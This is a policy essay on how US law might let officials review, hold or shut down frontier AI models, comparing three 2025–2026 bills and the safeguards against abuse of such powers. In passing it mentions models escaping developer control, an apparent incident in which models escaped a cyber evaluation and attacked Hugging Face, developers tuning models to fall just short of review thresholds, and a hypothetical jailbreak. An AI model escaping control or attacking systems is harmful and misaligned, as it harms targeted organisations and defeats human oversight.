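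In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability falls short because some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under this approach, a reviewer could check AI systems for a few catastrophic abilities and leave the rest to the courts, and a developer that passed the review would still be liable for harm the reviewer missed.

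## Ways to limit discretion while keeping early review

A reviewer who finds a catastrophic ability in a model needs rules on what to do next. In 2026 the Cato Institute, an AEI author, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all concluded that the executive branch should stop improvising those rules, but they disagree about how much power the rules should give officials.

### What each would allow

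Scholars at the Cato Institute want a statute with clear parameters that apply only to significant risks, and with checks that let Congress and the courts control the regulator. They leave open whether officials could hold back a model.

Bailey, the AEI author, wants officials to see models early and regularly without "seizing control of releases". He would build on a proposal from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to score the risks of AI models much as security experts score software flaws. Each severity level would trigger a response chosen in advance. Officials would have less room to improvise, but whoever assigned the score would have more influence. The highest score would presumably require some power to restrict a model, and Bailey doesn't say which official should have that power. His AEI colleague Lyons would prefer no mandate at all.

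The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one. It wants disclosure and court review whichever law the president uses. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Overriding one would be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel executive decisions without passing a law, which the president can veto. Restrictions could instead end unless Congress approved them, but Congress might fail to approve one that addressed a real danger.

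Anthropic would go furthest by letting the government block a release until the developer has dealt with the danger. The Center for American Progress would let the restriction expire.

### The safeguards and their costs

Published criteria make favouritism easier to detect, but developers may train their models to fall just short of the threshold, so officials will have to keep revising it. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. An electricity company would then get early access because it runs part of the grid, regardless of its relations with the White House.

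A narrow threshold limits review to listed dangers, such as hacking, which keeps officials from extending it to a model's politics. But it also means they can't act on a danger that nobody listed.

An equal-treatment rule would require officials who restrict one model to restrict others with the same ability. In June, such a rule would have forced the Commerce Department to answer Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5. But testing competitors takes time, and officials might hesitate to restrict any model if they would then have to shut down half the market. A sensible version might let them restrict the first model at once and give them two weeks to test the others.

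If release is automatic after a deadline, officials can't block a model by doing nothing. But an overworked reviewer might let a dangerous model through, or object on the last day to gain time. Officials can also pause the deadline by asking for more information, so a law needs to limit how often they may ask.

Holds on a model's release also need an end date, or officials may leave them in place. When waiting doesn't reduce the danger, as with a model that could help someone make a virus, officials would need a way to renew the hold, and renewals can become routine.

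Requiring officials to write down their reasons when they make a decision makes it harder for them to substitute better ones later. Judge Lin could tell from the date on the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic that it came after the punishment. Writing down reasons takes little work, but a document that describes a weakness in a model's safeguards would help attackers if it leaked.

The burden of proof also affects how much discretion officials have. If it falls on developers, officials can refuse almost anything, because no developer can prove that its model is safe in every use. But if officials had to prove that a model could probably guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, they couldn't block one that they thought had a 20 per cent chance of doing so. A law can avoid this by requiring officials to prove that the risk is serious, but not that the harm is likely.

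Court review prevents the department that ordered a hold from making the final decision on it. But it requires judges who know little about hacking to decide technical questions, and it takes engineers away from repairs to help the lawyers.

A civilian reviewer can be more open than the NSA, but it may know less about foreign adversaries and, like CAISI, may end up answering to the president's staff. A fixed term for its director would help keep the reviewer independent, although a bad director would then be harder to remove.

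Reports to Congress are easy to produce and can reveal patterns, such as five holds on the same company in a year. They work only if members are willing to embarrass a president of their own party.

### Three bills

Members of Congress have proposed three quite different powers in the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

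| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA | Secretary of Energy |
| Test | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident has occurred outside structured testing | The developer has not joined the testing programme or supplied what it asked for |
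| How long | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit stated | Until the developer complies; the programme ends after seven years |
| Appeal | A hearing in the department, then a federal court after a final order | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; an appeals court within 60 days | None stated |
| Fine | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | At least $1 million a day |

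The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file their details with the government each year, which is registration in Friedman's sense, but they would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator could see unredacted records and examine how the company uses its models internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

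The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, internal use or release. The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping with a weapon that isn't publicly available or escaping its developer's control, so bad medical advice would not qualify no matter how many people it hurt.

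On paper, the bill includes most of the safeguards. The Secretary must describe the danger and state what would end the order, and Congress gets a copy within three days. The developer first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time.

The bill is weak on court review. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. No court may consider whether the first order complied with the Act until the Secretary issues a final order, and if the Secretary instead lets the first order lapse after 45 days, no court may ever consider it. The order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so under this bill Anthropic would have received written reasons but probably no ruling from a judge.

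The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but the exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions. American judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear one anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing judicial review from the first day.

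Two other safeguards are weaker than they look. The Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official and could ignore their advice. The Act would also require final orders to be published, but not the first 45-day order. Its emergency section doesn't require equal treatment, though a court might strike down a final order if the Secretary couldn't explain why a similar model stayed on sale.

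*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also criticizes the bill for omitting the whistleblower protection that a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes. Without it, employees could lose their jobs for reporting a danger to the government. The bill would displace state rules on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. California's law protects some of those employees.

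The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already in use. It would require large companies to be able to shut their models down, and would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, argues that developers with good shutdown controls will "ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. That is a fair argument for having the controls, but a weaker one for letting an official order a shutdown.

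The order would have no end date, and a petition would fail if the Secretary ignored it for five days. But the developer could go to court immediately, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow. The definition of an incident is also loose enough to cover a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if no damage follows. An official could probably find such behavior in most frontier models.

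Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the proposal to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. That attack began in a cyber evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the exclusion might apply to it. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models escaped, but the sponsors would do better to say in the bill whether such incidents are covered.

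The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the only one of the three built around testing before release. It requires testing but not approval, although the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". A developer that joined the Energy Department's programme and handed over its code, training data or weights on request could release a model that did badly in testing. But officials could keep asking for more, and the bill gives them no deadline. A developer facing fines of at least $1 million a day would probably wait until officials said they were satisfied.

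None of the three bills seems to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to a committee in September 2025. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that isn't law when this Congress ends in January 2027.

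### One model under three systems

Suppose a developer plans to start selling a hosted model on 1 March. In February, testers find a jailbreak that lets an ordinary customer break into a well-defended company network in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer adds a filter and thinks it has solved the problem, but the officials reviewing the model aren't sure.

Under the unpublished voluntary framework, officials learn a model's result only if the developer submits the model or tells them. They can ask the developer to start with a small group of customers, and they needn't give reasons. An official could use that request to get an ally onto the list of early users. The developer can't tell whether officials cleared a competitor with the same score.

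If the developer refuses and releases the model anyway, officials can do little except issue an export order of doubtful legality. Such an order wouldn't stop an American criminal from using the model, unless the company had to shut it down for everyone. The framework therefore mainly constrains developers who are afraid to defy officials.

Under a full licence, the developer can't release the model on 1 March unless it shows that the filter works and the agency approves. The agency asks for 1,000 more attempts, then for a different network, and each request sounds reasonable. A hostile official can delay the launch for months without refusing approval, and a competitor can lobby for one more test. The licence guarantees that someone checks the filter, but the company's own staff can keep using the model, a thief can steal the weights, and customers may relax their defences once the model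 has a government licence.

A temporary hold would allow release by default instead of requiring approval first. Suppose the law requires early access for testers but lets the developer release the model on 1 March unless an official orders a delay. On 27 February the official signs an order that describes the break-in, lets software makers use the model for repairs, and expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. The judge reviews the test results in private, hears from the developer's engineers, and asks whether the jailbreak still works.

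An official with a grudge could still delay a launch by two weeks, or threaten to. If the government can't show that the filter fails, the model goes on sale in mid-March, perhaps with an undiscovered flaw. For this model, that seems the best of the three outcomes, because defenders will have had two weeks to make repairs.

A model that could help start an epidemic is a harder case. Two weeks of preparation would achieve little, so the judge would have to keep renewing the hold. The hold would then resemble a refused licence, except that the government would have to justify each renewal. If the judge wrongly ended the hold and the developer published the model's weights, the judge couldn't correct the mistake.

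### Secrets, emergencies and judges who defer

A government can keep its test questions secret, as driving examiners do, while publishing what the test measures and what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a developer disputes a result, because the developer may need to see the test to show that the result is wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on, and this provision has no exception for classified material. That is fair to the developer, but officials might leave their best evidence out of the case to keep it secret.

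Another solution is to let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence and argue against the government before a judge in private, so that the judge hears both sides. The American court that approves intelligence wiretaps usually hears only from the government, and it refused just a handful of the tens of thousands of applications it received in its first three decades. But its judges have pointed out that officials often amended weak requests before a decision.

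The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as outside assessors could also check secret benchmarks. Using them would take extra time and resources, but several already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

Some emergencies, such as an AI agent attacking hospitals, move too fast for any court, and officials should be able to order a shutdown first and explain it to a judge later. Such cases are probably rarer than officials will claim. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing from the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days. Officials probably had time to ask a judge for an order in the days between Amazon's discovery of the Fable jailbreak and the Commerce Department's letter.

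A mistaken shutdown can also be dangerous if a hospital or power company depends on the model. When officials write the rules, the AI Kill Switch Act would have them consider this risk and options such as moving customers to an earlier version.

Getting a case to court doesn't help much if the judge accepts whatever officials say about national security. The FRONTIER Act places the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the department's own hearing. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a hard test for a developer to meet.

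Congress could instead tell the court to decide for itself whether the evidence shows a catastrophic risk. It could also make holds expire unless a judge approves them, so that the government would no longer win by default when a judge hesitates. A rule of equal treatment would also help, because a judge who can't evaluate an exploit can still ask why a competitor with the same score stayed on the market.

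### Whether the limits would last

Libertarians reply that regulatory powers grow. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that the Hawley-Blumenthal programme "would be certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". Some supporters hope it will. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill "a great first step" and advocates a permanent system that would probably also cover models still in development. The bill itself directs the Energy Secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year, and to develop options for controlling superintelligence that could include nationalisation.

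Lawmakers can draft a review law so that its coverage expands more slowly. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials couldn't change which models are covered unless Congress passed a resolution approving the change. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Even so, a fixed computing threshold covers more models as developers train larger ones. The AI Kill Switch Act limits expansion least of the three, because Homeland Security would rewrite the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

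End dates are a less reliable limit. Congress put them on a major foreign surveillance law, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. By the time a programme is due to end, it has staff, contractors and supporters, and politicians don't want to be blamed for an attack that happens after they close it.

The other libertarian objection is that safeguards restrain only the officials who follow them. For example, Hegseth documented no milder alternatives before designating Anthropic. But Congress had required him to consider them, so Anthropic could enforce that requirement in court, and it won a preliminary order within a month.

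Under the FRONTIER Act, any official, including the president, who restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk must use the Act's emergency procedure. Otherwise the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can sue. This rule would have been a strong defence against the June export order if Commerce had admitted to acting on that ground. But an official could avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as foreign military use. The rule also wouldn't have affected Hegseth's designation.

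The clause might also apply to an informal request to delay a release, though few developers would want to sue over one. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress would list orders, so it would omit requests that succeeded without one. Congress could require officials to record and report every request to delay or limit a model. An official could still leave a phone call out of the record, but that would break the law, and the developer would know.
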